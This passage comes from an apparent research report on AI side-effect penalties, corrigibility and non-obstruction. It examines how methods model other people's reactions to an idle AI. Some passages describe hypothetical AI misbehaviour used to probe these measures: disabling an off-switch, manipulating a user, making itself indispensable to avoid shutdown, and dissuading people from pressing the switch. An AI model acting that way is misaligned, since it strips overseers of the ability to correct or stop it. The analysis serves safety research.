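The measured impact can depend on how long people have to adapt. Suppose that when an AI idles, a firm loses 8 units of output in the first week and nothing afterwards. The average weekly impact is 8 over one week and about 0.15 over a year, and measuring only the final state gives zero. The total loss is 8 over both periods, which is a reason to penalise the total rather than the average, though the designer still has to know how long the losses last.

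Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT provided a test. The country's data protection authority imposed the ban on 31 March over privacy concerns and lifted it four weeks later. Two teams of researchers used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare software developers in Italy with developers in nearby countries.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days on each side of the ban. They found no clear change in overall output, though Italians closed fewer issues (logged bugs and requests). Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, perhaps because they no longer had to deal with faulty code from ChatGPT. The effect then shrank. Italians also looked for ways around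 the ban. Google searches about virtual private networks, which can hide a user's country, jumped on the first working day and returned to normal over the next three.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version that the 2024 paper replaces, reported that output fell by around 50% for two working days and then recovered. That figure refers to software releases by users who listed an employer. Releases are rare, and the broader measures of output showed no clear drop.

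*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. The data include new projects, code changes and proposed changes by 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal. Italian output was 6.4% lower during the ban than the comparison predicts. The weekly gaps were 7.9%, 2.9%, 0.7% and 7.4%, rather than shrinking each week as they should have if people were steadily adapting, though only the first and last are statistically significant, the last weakly. Output among the newest quarter of users fell by 15.2% and hadn't fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced users showed no significant change.

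The two teams disagree about the direction of the effect on beginners. They also disagree about overall output in the first week of the ban, when they were observing almost the same days, so a brief gain followed by a longer loss can't explain all of their disagreement. They used different measures of output, comparison countries and definitions of a beginner, and any of these could be responsible.

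They even disagree about which alternatives were available in the idle world. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Italians could still use rival chatbots such as Claude and Bard. Bonabi and colleagues give later European release dates for both and conclude that no general-purpose alternative was available. GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant, was available throughout, but Bonabi and colleagues doubt that many people switched to it, because they found similar losses in programming languages that it supported and ones that it didn't.

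By 2026 switching was much easier. Anthropic released Fable 5, its strongest publicly available model, on 9 June. Three days later it disabled Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for everyone, because the US government had barred it from giving foreigners access, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

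*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in those three days with 8,908 users of Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. While Fable 5 was available, 82.3% of the Fable 5 users' labelled code proposals named it. They stopped using it within a day of the order. During the suspension, only 0.9% of their labelled proposals named Fable 5, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. They didn't slow down, opening 4.8 proposals per developer per day before the release and 5.0 during the suspension. The estimated effect of access to Fable 5 was a 1.4 percentage point increase in the share of proposals accepted within a week, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

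The developers adapted very quickly, but adapting was easy because they had used the new model for only three days and were going back to a tool they knew. The measure could also have missed a decline in code quality, since in a sample of 2,019 proposals, authors had accepted 95% of the merged work themselves.

Data on customers are less clear. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), which draws on spending by the finance company's clients, reports that the share of US businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4%. But a business can keep paying while using the models less. On OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, Anthropic's share of traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of the release to 17.6% two weeks later. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), which reports these figures, attributes most of the loss to GLM, a family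 of Chinese models that it says went from nothing to 6.7%. But its daily data show that an older GLM model already had nearly 2% of the traffic in early June, and a new version came out during the suspension, so some users would probably have moved anyway.

When Fable 5 came back, most of its early users didn't go back to using it as they had before. In the first half of July, only 26.9% of the labelled proposals in Hua's group named it. These users may have settled on Opus 4.8 during the suspension. They may also have been put off by the terms of the return, which according to *Quantitative Analysis* included a weekly usage cap and a coming switch to paid credits. Price seems to have mattered to businesses too. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that a month later Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens (units of text) that businesses bought from Anthropic, and 11.4% of their spending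 on its models.

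## What do published side-effect penalties assume about other people?

The developers who lost Fable 5 went back to an older model within a day. Few side-effect penalties can account for a decision like that, because their designers usually specify other people's behaviour as part of the environment before the AI starts work. Not all designers discuss this choice, but each definition and experiment shows which of the four counterfactuals it uses.

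### An AI that never started

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) compare the actual world with one in which the attempt to switch the AI on failed. To make that second world possible, they imagine the start-up signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. The AI's penalty, R, measures how much the world where the signal gets through differs from the world where it is blocked.

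Everyone expects the signal to get through, so any preparations they have made are for a working AI. If the gas blocks the signal, they find out afterwards and respond as they naturally would, which this report calls re-optimising after the fact.

Armstrong and Levinstein address this response in a footnote. They expect people would begin to doubt their estimate of the odds and probably just try switching the AI on again. They suggest that designers could adapt existing proposals to make the AI disregard both reactions. People in the comparison world would then react naturally, except that they would have neither of the two most likely reactions.

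They also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people can't see whether it is running. Any visible difference between the two worlds would then come from the AI's decisions, not its mere existence. This brings the comparison closer to holding people's policies fixed, since people with the same beliefs in both worlds have no reason to change their plans until something comes out of the box. But if people expect a report from the AI every morning, they can still infer from a week without one that it isn't running.

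One version of R describes the world by billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is a full list of values for these variables,

R = max over V of | P(V | AI on) − P(V | AI off) |

Because R compares probabilities, it counts someone's reaction to the AI only if the AI could have predicted it, so an AI that understands people better is penalised for more of what they do. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for Alice partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. Suppose the winner were the only variable R measured. If the AI gave Alice an even chance whether or not it was on, R would be zero. If it knew that apricots would decide the election, Alice's chance would rise from ½ to 1 and R would be ½.

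Armstrong and Levinstein ran no experiments. As late as 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working penalty based on the comparison of probabilities.

### People as scripted parts of a gridworld

Later designers made the comparison easier to compute by giving the AI an explicit "do nothing" action and testing it in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. Krakovna and colleagues measure deviation by relative reachability, the average loss in how easily the AI could get to each possible state:

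d(s′; b) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s′; x), 0)

Here s′ is the actual state, b is the baseline state, |S| is the number of states, and R(b; x) is a number from 0 to 1 that is higher when the AI could get from b to x more quickly.

Krakovna and colleagues mention other agents, along with the forces of nature, as things that change the environment without the AI's help. In their experiments, they use a perfect model of the environment to compute what would happen if the AI did nothing, so a simulated person runs the same code whether or not the AI acts. This is the fixed-policy counterfactual, although they don't discuss whether the person might want a different policy if the AI did nothing.

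They test for interference in the sushi restaurant described earlier. The AI earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it pushes the dish off the conveyor belt. On their scale, 1 is ideal behaviour and 0 means the AI takes the dish away.

With no penalty, the AI scored 0.8, because it had no reason to prefer either route and mostly left the dish alone. With relative reachability measured from the starting state, it scored 0. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights for each design and kept the best, so none of the eight prevented the interference. With either inaction baseline, the score was close to 1. Attainable utility, a measure based on how well the AI could do at various goals, gave the same pattern. Measuring either penalty from the starting state was therefore worse for the customer than using no penalty.

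This result depends on letting the customer react. Suppose the AI takes the dish, so the customer eats nothing. If the designer holds him to that action in the idle world too, the comparison misses the lost meal. But the test can't distinguish a fixed policy from re-optimising, because the customer has no alternative, such as ordering something else or leaving for another restaurant.

Both measures also score a state by what the AI could do from it. Neither includes the customer's hunger, so his dinner affects the score only if it changes the AI's own options.

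Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the attainable utility penalty. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the AI loses points for changing how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the AI could expect for goal i if it took action a in state s, and ∅ is doing nothing. The full method divides this sum by a scaling term and multiplies the result by a weight.

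Turner and colleagues chose the stepwise baseline partly to allow for the reactions of other agents, such as humans, who keep rearranging the world as the AI acts. The baseline accounts for past reactions. If a shopkeeper has already moved her stall because of the AI, the stall has moved in both of the worlds being compared. But the transition rule is fixed from then on, so she can't change her policy in response to the AI's next action.

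The second Q-value has a further oddity. It describes an AI that does nothing for one step and then pursues goal i as well as it can, while everyone around it carries on under the old rule. One of Turner and colleagues' tests shows why this matters. The AI will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal pays one point for every step the AI stays on, and each later step counts 0.996 times as much as the one before. The two values are then

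disable the switch now: 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250
do nothing now: 0.996 / (1 − 0.996) = 249

Doing nothing is worth almost as much as disabling the switch, because the AI could still disable it on the next step. Comparing disabling the switch with being shut down would give a penalty of 250, but comparing it with one step of doing nothing gives a penalty of 1. A version of the AI that used this one-step comparison failed the test. Running both worlds forward with the AI idle, as in the open-door example, gives the shutdown time to happen in the world where the switch still works. The comparison can include what other people would do to an idle AI only if the AI stays idle long enough for them to do it.

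Two of the other tests contain a human. In one, the AI must avoid bumping into him as he paces back and forth across its path. In the other, it must avoid blocking a pallet that is moving towards him. The AI scores 1 for reaching the goal and loses 2 for causing the side effect, but it does not observe the deduction. The pacing human makes the same movements whatever the AI does, until a collision removes him, so holding his actions fixed is equivalent to holding his policy fixed.

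These worlds also end too soon for anyone to come to rely on what the AI has done. An episode in Turner and colleagues' tests lasts at most 20 steps. Naiff and Goel warn that an AI trying to reverse changes it made long ago could do severe harm, because people may have made decisions based on them. Suppose an AI drained a marsh ten years ago and families have since built houses there. Under the initial inaction baseline, the idle world has a marsh and no houses, so flooding the land again could bring the world closer to the baseline. Naiff and Goel are less worried about reversing recent changes, such as closing a door on the way out, and suggest a compromise in which the AI compares whole plans over a limited period.

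### Counting what other people lose

A designer can also measure the effect on other people directly. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add other agents' prospects to the AI's reward when it finishes its task. Leaving out the discount on future rewards, the total is

α₁ × (AI's task reward) + α₂ × Σ P(V) · V(final state)

V is a value function, which gives the reward another agent can expect from a given state. The AI may not know who will come along or what they want, so it gives each V a probability, P(V), of being the right one. The weights α₁ and α₂ determine how much the AI's own reward and other agents' expected reward count.

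This formula rewards help as well as discouraging harm. Alamdari and colleagues also give a version closer to an impact penalty, which replaces V(final state) with the smaller of V(final state) and V(starting state). The AI then loses points for making others worse off and gains nothing for making them better off. In one example, the AI plays with a doll and leaves it for whoever comes next. It carries the doll closer to most of the other agents under the first formula, but leaves it where it was under the second because moving it would make one agent worse off.

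Alamdari and colleagues explicitly assume that the other agents follow policies they have already learned. In the main version of their method, those agents also wait until the AI has finished before they act. If nothing else changes in the meantime, an idle AI would have left the starting state as it was, so comparing against that state gives a counterfactual in which the other agents' policies are held fixed.

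Holding other agents' policies fixed introduces little error when they act only after the AI has finished. If an agent's policy is already optimal from any state it might find, the agent would gain nothing by revising it at that point. The comparison leaves out only what the agent could have done in advance to prepare. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that real agents don't usually take turns like this, though a household robot that works while the residents are out comes close.

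The assumption matters more when everyone acts at once. In another experiment, the AI and a second agent must each make a box in a factory that needs a key, with only one key available. The second agent follows a fixed script, waiting for the key if necessary and putting it back when finished. The AI gives its own reward a weight of 1, and the experimenters vary the weight it gives the second agent's reward.

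| Weight on the second agent | What the AI does | AI's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| From 1/90 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowers the AI's reward by 1 point and raises the other agent's by 90, so it is worthwhile once the weight passes 1/90. Going second lowers the AI's reward by 8 points and raises the other agent's by 8, so the next threshold is 1.

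In the last row, the AI relies on the second agent to return the key. The first row shows that an agent who cares only about itself saves a point by keeping it. If the second agent could revise its policy, it would have a reason to keep the key, and the considerate AI would never make its box. Alamdari and colleagues' experiment can't show this because they fix the second agent's policy so that the AI still faces an ordinary single-agent problem.

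Caring about one person can also lead the AI to restrain another. In a third example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. With a weight of 1 on the owner, the AI walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it also gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces the next agent to take the long way too. The fence is worth building because, at that weight, a single trespass counts as a loss of 200. The AI assumes the next agent will cross the garden unless something stops it, because that agent's policy is fixed and the AI has no option to ask it to go around.

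### A driver who plans again

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, let the other person choose afresh. They charge a self-driving car for the inconvenience it causes a human driver:

courtesy cost = max(0, driver's actual cost − driver's cost in the alternative)

A driver's cost rises with things like braking hard, going too slowly and getting too close to other cars. Sun and colleagues try three alternatives:

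- The car isn't on the road.
- The car does whatever would help the driver most.
- The car carries on as it was, for example at the same speed.

All three calculate the lowest cost the driver could achieve by replanning her own movements, as their equations make explicit. They assume she also replans in the actual world, best-responding to the car's plan without trying to influence it, which is Stackelberg reasoning with the car as leader.

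The driver can adjust to the alternative only over the next second, because each calculation starts from where both cars are now and looks ahead ten steps of a tenth of a second. It leaves out the possibility that she would have taken a different road if she had known the car would be there. Of the four counterfactuals, this one is the closest to re-optimising after the fact.

Suppose a car cuts in front of a driver and she brakes, at a cost of 5. If she can plan again for an empty road, she keeps her speed there, at a cost of 0, so the car's courtesy cost is 5. If we instead hold her to her actual movements, she brakes on the empty road too, at a cost of, say, 4, and the courtesy cost is only 1. This agrees with the earlier rule that letting a single person re-optimise can only increase the measured harm to that person.

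In Sun and colleagues' simulations of lane changes, the choice of alternative made no difference because the driver would have kept her speed in each one. The simulated road was one-tenth of real size, and both cars began at 0.85 metres per second. With no courtesy term, the merging car moved into a small gap and made the driver brake. As the weight on courtesy rose, the merging car left a larger gap, until she no longer had to brake. When both cars began at 0.9 metres per second, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind her.

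The three baselines for the car's behaviour led to different outcomes at a junction where a human driver wanted to turn right and the self-driving car was coming straight on from her left. If the car were absent or helpful in the baseline, she could turn at once, so making her wait carried a courtesy cost and the car let her go first. If the car kept its present speed in the baseline, she would have had to slow down anyway, so making her wait added nothing to her cost and the car went first. She planned again in all three cases, so the difference came entirely from the baseline. Designers therefore still need to choose a good baseline after deciding how to model people's responses.

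A car that is very courteous to one person could get in another's way. In one simulation, an obstacle forced the car to use the oncoming lane while a human driver was approaching and a third vehicle was waiting behind. The car was programmed to be courteous only to the human driver, so it backed up and blocked the third vehicle until she had passed.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether people drive this way. They fitted two cost functions, one with a courtesy term and one without, to 100 of 153 lane changes recorded on Interstate 80 in California, then used each to predict the other 53. The one with the courtesy term predicted the drivers' behaviour more accurately. This supports the idea that people try not to inconvenience each other. It is weaker evidence about the comparison world, because the recordings show only how the surrounding drivers responded to cars that were there. Sun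 and colleagues justify the courtesy term by citing evidence that people are not perfectly rational and feel losses more than gains, but the driver in their model always finds the best plan.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* combines an attainable-utility penalty with concern for another person. The test is based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The AI earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for each step. It gets no task reward for a rescue and no explicit instruction to spare the vats.

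Two extra terms compare each action with doing nothing for one step. The first penalises the AI for reducing its own ability to pursue random goals. The second rewards it for improving the other person's prospects, which it estimates from how well it could pursue the same goals if it were where the person is. It can do this because it has fallen into vats during training and learned that it can't get out.

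The other person never moves, so the four counterfactuals all give the same physical result. But the second term assumes that the person, once free, could do whatever the AI could, just as skilfully. This avoids having to learn what the person wants, but it treats them as a copy of the AI.

In a simple layout with a trapped person, an AI with the side-effect penalty but not this second term left 99.7% of the vats intact and rescued the person 0.3% of the time. The person would also stay trapped if the AI did nothing, so the penalty counts walking past as no impact. With both terms, the AI rescued the person 99.8% of the time. It hadn't just learned to smash vats, since it left 99.2% of them intact in the same layout with nobody trapped. In a harder layout that required a detour, it rescued the person 99.7% of the time and left about half of the vats intact.

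An AI could also make a person's position worse by weakening their control over it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, includes an impact penalty in a framework for corrigibility, which means an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The AI has five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. For k auxiliary goals u₁ to uₖ, the low-impact term penalises

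(1/k) Σᵢ | E[uᵢ in the reference world] − E[uᵢ after the AI acts] |

In the 2025 version, doing nothing leaves the entire world unchanged, so the reference world is the present. No time passes in it, so other people don't repeat their actions or follow their policies. This resembles the starting-state baseline, with a new start at every step, and matches none of the four counterfactuals.

In the version published in February 2026, Nayebi lets the reference world run for one step with the AI idle while the people and everything else carry on. Suppose a technician has a 10% chance of disconnecting the off-switch during the next step, whatever the AI does, and one auxiliary goal is a working switch. Under the 2025 definition, the chance of a working switch falls from 1 to 0.9, so the gap for that goal is 0.1 even though the AI didn't cause the drop. Under the 2026 definition, the chance is 0.9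 in both worlds and the gap is zero. Nayebi specifies that the environment, not the AI's policy, determines how the reference world develops, which makes this a fixed-policy counterfactual.

The 2026 version also offers a different kind of auxiliary goal. It measures the highest probability that the AI is shut down within a set number of steps while it idles, across every policy that the people and their surroundings could follow. This lets people re-optimise, but only to get the AI shut down. The AI would incur a penalty for hiding the switch, which lowers this probability, but not for talking everyone out of wanting to press it, because they still could. Nayebi's other terms, such as truthfulness, would have to cover that case. The paper supports the framework with proofs and doesn't offer it as a finished solution for current language models.

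For language-model agents, Overman and Bayati generalise the attainable utility penalty by replacing its Q-values with any scoring function the designer chooses. Because the penalty's weight rises after bad outcomes, they can guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of such outcomes. If changes in people's behaviour led to more bad outcomes, the AI would become more cautious. But a higher weight wouldn't correct the scores, so an AI that wrongly predicted what would happen if it did nothing could become more cautious about the wrong actions.

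Other recent work studies how agents treat people without comparing outcomes to a world in which the agent does nothing. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) examines 120 trajectories and reports that agents paid attention to others, coordinated with them and adjusted their own role more often as difficulties mounted. The study deliberately doesn't judge whether each response was appropriate, so an agent that took over a colleague's work could count as adjusting its role whether or not the colleague was about to do that work. Telling those cases apart would require estimating what the colleague would have done if the agent had done nothing.

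The table lists the methods that do define a comparison world.

| Method | Other people in the comparison world | Do the designers say so? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Levinstein | Re-optimise after the fact, or nearly keep their policies if a box hides the AI | Partly, in a footnote | People may switch the AI on again |
| Krakovna and colleagues | Fixed policies | Only by treating people as part of the environment | Nobody can find a substitute |
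| Turner and colleagues | Fixed policies from the latest action on | Partly | Past reactions count, new plans don't |
| Alamdari and colleagues | Fixed policies | Yes | The AI may rely on favours that others have reason to stop doing |
| Sun and colleagues | Re-optimise from their present position | Yes | The driver's measured inconvenience is larger |
| *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* | Never move | Yes | People can't help themselves |
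| Nayebi, 2025 version | Frozen in the present | Yes | The AI may answer for what others do |
| Nayebi, 2026 version | Fixed policies, except in one optional goal | Yes | Others' usual behaviour cancels out |

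## What if impact is measured by what people can still achieve?

Designers can also judge an AI by comparing what a person could achieve with it switched on and with it switched off. Turner and colleagues' penalty uses the AI's own attainable utility, but the same idea applies to people. Because "could" means "with the best available plan", the measure lets that person re-optimise, but it leaves open whether anyone else does.

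Suppose a woman on an island wants to reach the mainland, and an AI runs a ferry. The crossing is worth 8 to her. If the ferry stops and she still waits on the pier as usual, she gets 0. Her attainable utility without the ferry is 4, because she could row across instead. A ride in her neighbour's motorboat would be worth 7, but he sold the boat when the ferry started. If we hold his sale fixed, the AI adds 8 − 4 = 4 to what she can achieve. If we let him re-optimise, knowing there would be no ferry, he keeps the boat and the AI adds only 8 − 7 = 1. By the earlier rule for a single responder, her own re-optimising could only lower the AI's measured impact, but his could have raised or lowered it.

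### Dogs, donuts and pancakes

In 2020 Turner proposed a standard called non-obstruction. An AI meets it if switching the AI on doesn't lower the value a human attains for any goal in some set S:

V_P(on, pol(P)) ≥ V_P(off, pol(P)) for every goal P in S

The policy function pol takes a goal and returns the plan the human would follow if she had that goal. V_P is the expected value of that plan, judged by goal P and given the AI's policy.

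Turner illustrates this with a small game. The human first decides whether to switch the AI on. If she leaves it off, she chooses between donuts and dogs. If she switches it on, the AI chooses between pancakes, donuts and dogs, and she makes no further choices. The table adds values for three goals she might have.

| Her goal | AI off | AI picks pancakes | AI picks donuts | AI picks dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
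| Dogs 10, pancakes 6, donuts 4 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Donuts 10, pancakes 6, dogs 4 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Pancakes 10, dogs 6, donuts 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

Whatever the AI picks, at least one goal does worse than it would with the AI off. The AI has to pick without knowing her goal, whereas she can act on it. If the AI let her choose between all three options, no goal would do worse, and the third goal would do better. Turner connects non-obstruction with corrigibility because an AI that leaves people in control can serve many goals without knowing which one they have.

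The policy function, pol, is the same throughout the table, but the plan it returns changes from row to row because she would do different things for different goals. Within a row, a single plan covers both branches of the game, with the AI on and with it off. She makes the switching decision herself, so an idle AI never surprises her. She re-optimises fully in both branches if pol returns the best plan for every goal, and otherwise adapts only as well as its plans allow.

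Turner's game has only two players, so everyone else's reactions must already be in the game tree. This has an awkward consequence, which Turner points out. Suppose that if this AI stays off, somebody else will soon switch on an AI that kills everyone. Then an AI that kills everyone today is "not obstructive" because people would have attained almost nothing anyway, which is the replaceability excuse again. The definition can also err the other way, by counting a friendly AI as obstructive if switching it on happens to set off a nuclear bomb through a freak chain of events. Turner accepts both results because the definition concerns what actually happens, not what the AI was trying to do.

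### People who plan badly

In a reply to the proposal, Joe Collman objected that it relies on people being good at pursuing their goals. Suppose the AI takes away the ferry and gives the islander a helicopter, but no flying lessons. With a perfect plan she gets across faster than before, so a measure that assumes perfect planning counts this as help, though she would probably crash. More generally, Collman argued, an AI could pass while leaving people better off if they act well and arbitrarily badly off if they don't.

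Using people's real abilities causes a different problem. Collman expected that people without the AI would become very powerful but might aim at the wrong target, so they would do extremely well on a few goals and badly on the rest. A non-obstructive AI has to preserve those few successes. In one of his examples, people can't yet tell whether they want P or Q, and their current plan is ideal for Q but only 40% as good as the best plan for P. The AI could suggest a plan that is 99% as good for Q and much better for P. Doing so would lower the value they attain for Q, so a non-obstructive AI isn't allowed to suggest it.

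Turner replied that non-obstruction was a way to understand why we want corrigible AI, and that nobody should train an AI to satisfy it directly. He added that if people plan badly enough, an AI that lets them correct it won't lead to good outcomes either. He also suggested a small tolerance, and Collman agreed that it would deal with the likely cases. For example, an AI might pass if people keep at least 98% of what they could have attained for each goal.

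A tolerance creates its own problem when there are many AIs. If each of fifty systems reduces what people can attain by 2% compared with that system being off, each stays within the tolerance, but together they leave people with 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, of what they could attain without any of them. Turner described a similar decline, in which companies deploy one system after another to make people click on adverts. Each makes only a small difference by the time it arrives, and a weak but well-meaning AI that comes last can hardly help anyone. He proposed comparing with the world before any of this began, such as the early 21st century. That would detect the decline, but it brings back the problems of a starting-state baseline.

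### Obeying an instruction to shut down

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use non-obstruction in a theorem about shutdown. In their model, the AI acts, the human decides whether to ask it to shut down, and the AI then acts again. They represent a change in the human's goal as a pair of changes, one to what she values and one to how she behaves. An AI is non-obstructive if, for every pair on a list, the human does at least as well as she would if the AI shut down. The modeller specifies her behaviour directly, and it needn't be a best response to anything.

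An AI is obedient if it always shuts down when the person asks, including in situations where she wouldn't normally ask. She is vigilant if she asks whenever, given what she knows, shutting down would be better for her than letting the AI continue. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI is obedient and keeps her vigilant if and only if it is non-obstructive under every pair of changes that leaves her vigilance intact. The first direction holds because a person who always stops the AI when stopping is better can't end up worse off than if it had stopped. For the other direction, they show that any lapse in obedience or vigilance could do arbitrarily great harm to someone with certain values.

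An AI can know what people want and still be obstructive. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what he asks, but knows his values well enough to shut down whenever he needs it to. If he came to care only about being obeyed, he would get −1 from this chatbot, compared with 0 if it shut down.

The theorem also leaves a gap, because an AI can make itself indispensable. Suppose the ferry AI begins by sinking every boat on the island. Its ferry is so expensive that the islanders are at −10, compared with 0 before it came, but without any ferry they would be at −50. Because −10 is better than −50, a vigilant islander doesn't ask the AI to stop, and it passes the test. Carey and Everitt add a third condition, caution, which requires that people could shut the AI down without ending up below a neutral level of 0. Turner's original comparison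 detects the harm without this condition, because its baseline is never having switched the AI on. The theorem's comparison starts after the AI's first action, so its baseline includes the sunken boats, much like the open door in a stepwise comparison.

### Power when others have plans too

Turner had earlier defined a measure called POWER, written in capitals to separate it from the everyday word. It is the best reward an agent could get, averaged over a range of goals it might have. midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extend it to several players. (These are the usernames of Jacob Stavrianos and Turner.) Player i's POWER is

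POWER(i, σ) = E[ max over aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ]

The goal tᵢ is random, aᵢ is the player's action, σ₋ᵢ is everyone else's strategies, and fᵢ is the expected reward. Player i chooses an action separately for each goal, while the others keep their existing strategies.

Suppose the striker in a penalty kick gets a point for scoring and the goalkeeper gets it for a save. The keeper saves the shot if he dives to the correct side. If the striker always shoots left and the keeper always dives left, the keeper's POWER is 1, because diving left works every time. The striker's POWER is also 1, because she could score every time by shooting right. Their POWER adds up to 2, although each kick is worth only 1 point. If both chose sides at random, each would have a POWER of ½, for a total of 1.

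midco and TurnTrout prove that this is a general pattern. In any game where the players' rewards always add up to the same number, their total POWER is at least that number, and equals it only in a Nash equilibrium. Outside equilibrium, the measure counts a mistake twice. The player who makes it could correct it, and an opponent could exploit it.

This makes POWER a strange guide to impact. Suppose an AI coach persuades the keeper to dive at random while the striker keeps shooting left. The striker's POWER falls from 1 to ½ because her best option is now worse, yet she scores half the time instead of never. In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that, by this measure, people collectively have more power the worse they all play. Turner replied that ordinary intuitions about power are wrong here, because better play does leave others fewer mistakes to exploit.

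Turner had first considered defining a player's power as what they could achieve if everyone else did their worst to stop them, but he decided this wasn't quite right. In a single-agent problem, an agent's power depends on the state it is in, and in a game it should likewise depend on what the other players are actually doing. According to the post, a team is also rarely perfectly for you or against you. A worst-case measure would miss an important kind of impact. If an AI turned all your colleagues against you, your power by that measure wouldn't change, because it is calculated as if they were already against you.

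Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, test what happens to people an AI isn't trying to help. In their simulated grids, an assistant moves boxes to help a user while a bystander pursues its own goal. The researchers measure how strongly the bystander's actions determine where things end up, then compare this with the bystander's influence in the same grid under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The bystander has 2 bits of influence if four different moves lead to four different places, and none if boxes block the way so that every move leads to the same place.

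The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the generated grids, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. More capable assistants didn't always do more damage. But Yang and colleagues state that they keep the user's and bystander's policies fixed. Their measure also uses the bystander's actual actions, so it doesn't let even the person being measured re-optimise. The percentages therefore describe bystanders who never learn to expect the next box.

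### A teammate who stops cooperating

Instead of assuming that others always follow their policies or always do their worst, a designer can plan for a single bad step. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define a teammate's power over an agent as

power = expected reward if the teammate follows its policy − expected reward if it does its worst for one step

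After that step the teammate returns to its policy, and all the others keep theirs throughout. Each agent then maximises its task reward minus a weight λ times the power that others have over it. Li and Dennis prove that, for any λ, a finite game has an equilibrium in which every agent does this.

In their simplest game, a player can choose between a risky option worth 3, which the other player could reduce to 0, and a safe option worth 2 whatever the other player does. The risky option gives the other player a power of 3, so its total is 3 − 3λ. This is less than the safe option's 2 when λ exceeds ⅓.

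An agent has to apply the penalty at every step, not just when it makes its first plan. Otherwise, it would prepare for one failure and then, once a teammate had failed, plan as if nobody would ever fail again.

The main experiment uses a simulated kitchen where one cook makes onion soup and the other makes tomato soup. Each cook has their own pot, and they share a closer one. Together they finish nine soups if one uses the shared pot, and eight if neither does. But a cook who uses the shared pot can lose a soup if the other drops in the wrong ingredient. In a second version the ingredients are chemicals, and mixing them causes an explosion that loses the cooks 100,000 points. The table shows averages over five runs for ordinary training and for a method that subtracts the power penalty at every step.

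| Kitchen | Training | Task reward | Power over each cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, λ = 0.25 | Task reward only | 104.9 | 217 and 204 |
| Soup, λ = 0.25 | With power penalty | 94.4 | 86 and 77 |
| Explosion, λ = 0.0001 | Task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 and 242,364 |
| Explosion, λ = 0.0001 | With power penalty | 94.2 | 138 and 132 |

In both kitchens, the cooks gave up about a tenth of their reward to become much less dependent on each other. Li and Dennis also tried disrupting the teammate at random during training, with probability λ at each step. That worked nearly as well for soup. In the explosion kitchen, with a disruption on only one step in 10,000, the cooks still had very high power over each other, at 297,351 and 78,370.

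If we measured an AI's power over people this way, we would compare against its worst action rather than against an idle AI. A ferry AI in the middle of a crossing would have great power over its passengers even if it never misbehaved. But if every action available to an AI takes 10 points from someone, the AI would have no power over that person, because its worst action is no worse than the others. Because the deviation lasts one step, the measure is not very informative about an AI or a teammate that leaves for good. Li and Dennis leave longer deviations to future work.

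### Counting the goals people can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, make people's power the AI's whole objective. For each goal g a person might have, the AI (which they call a robot) estimates V(g), the chance that she would reach it if she tried. Her power, in bits, is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

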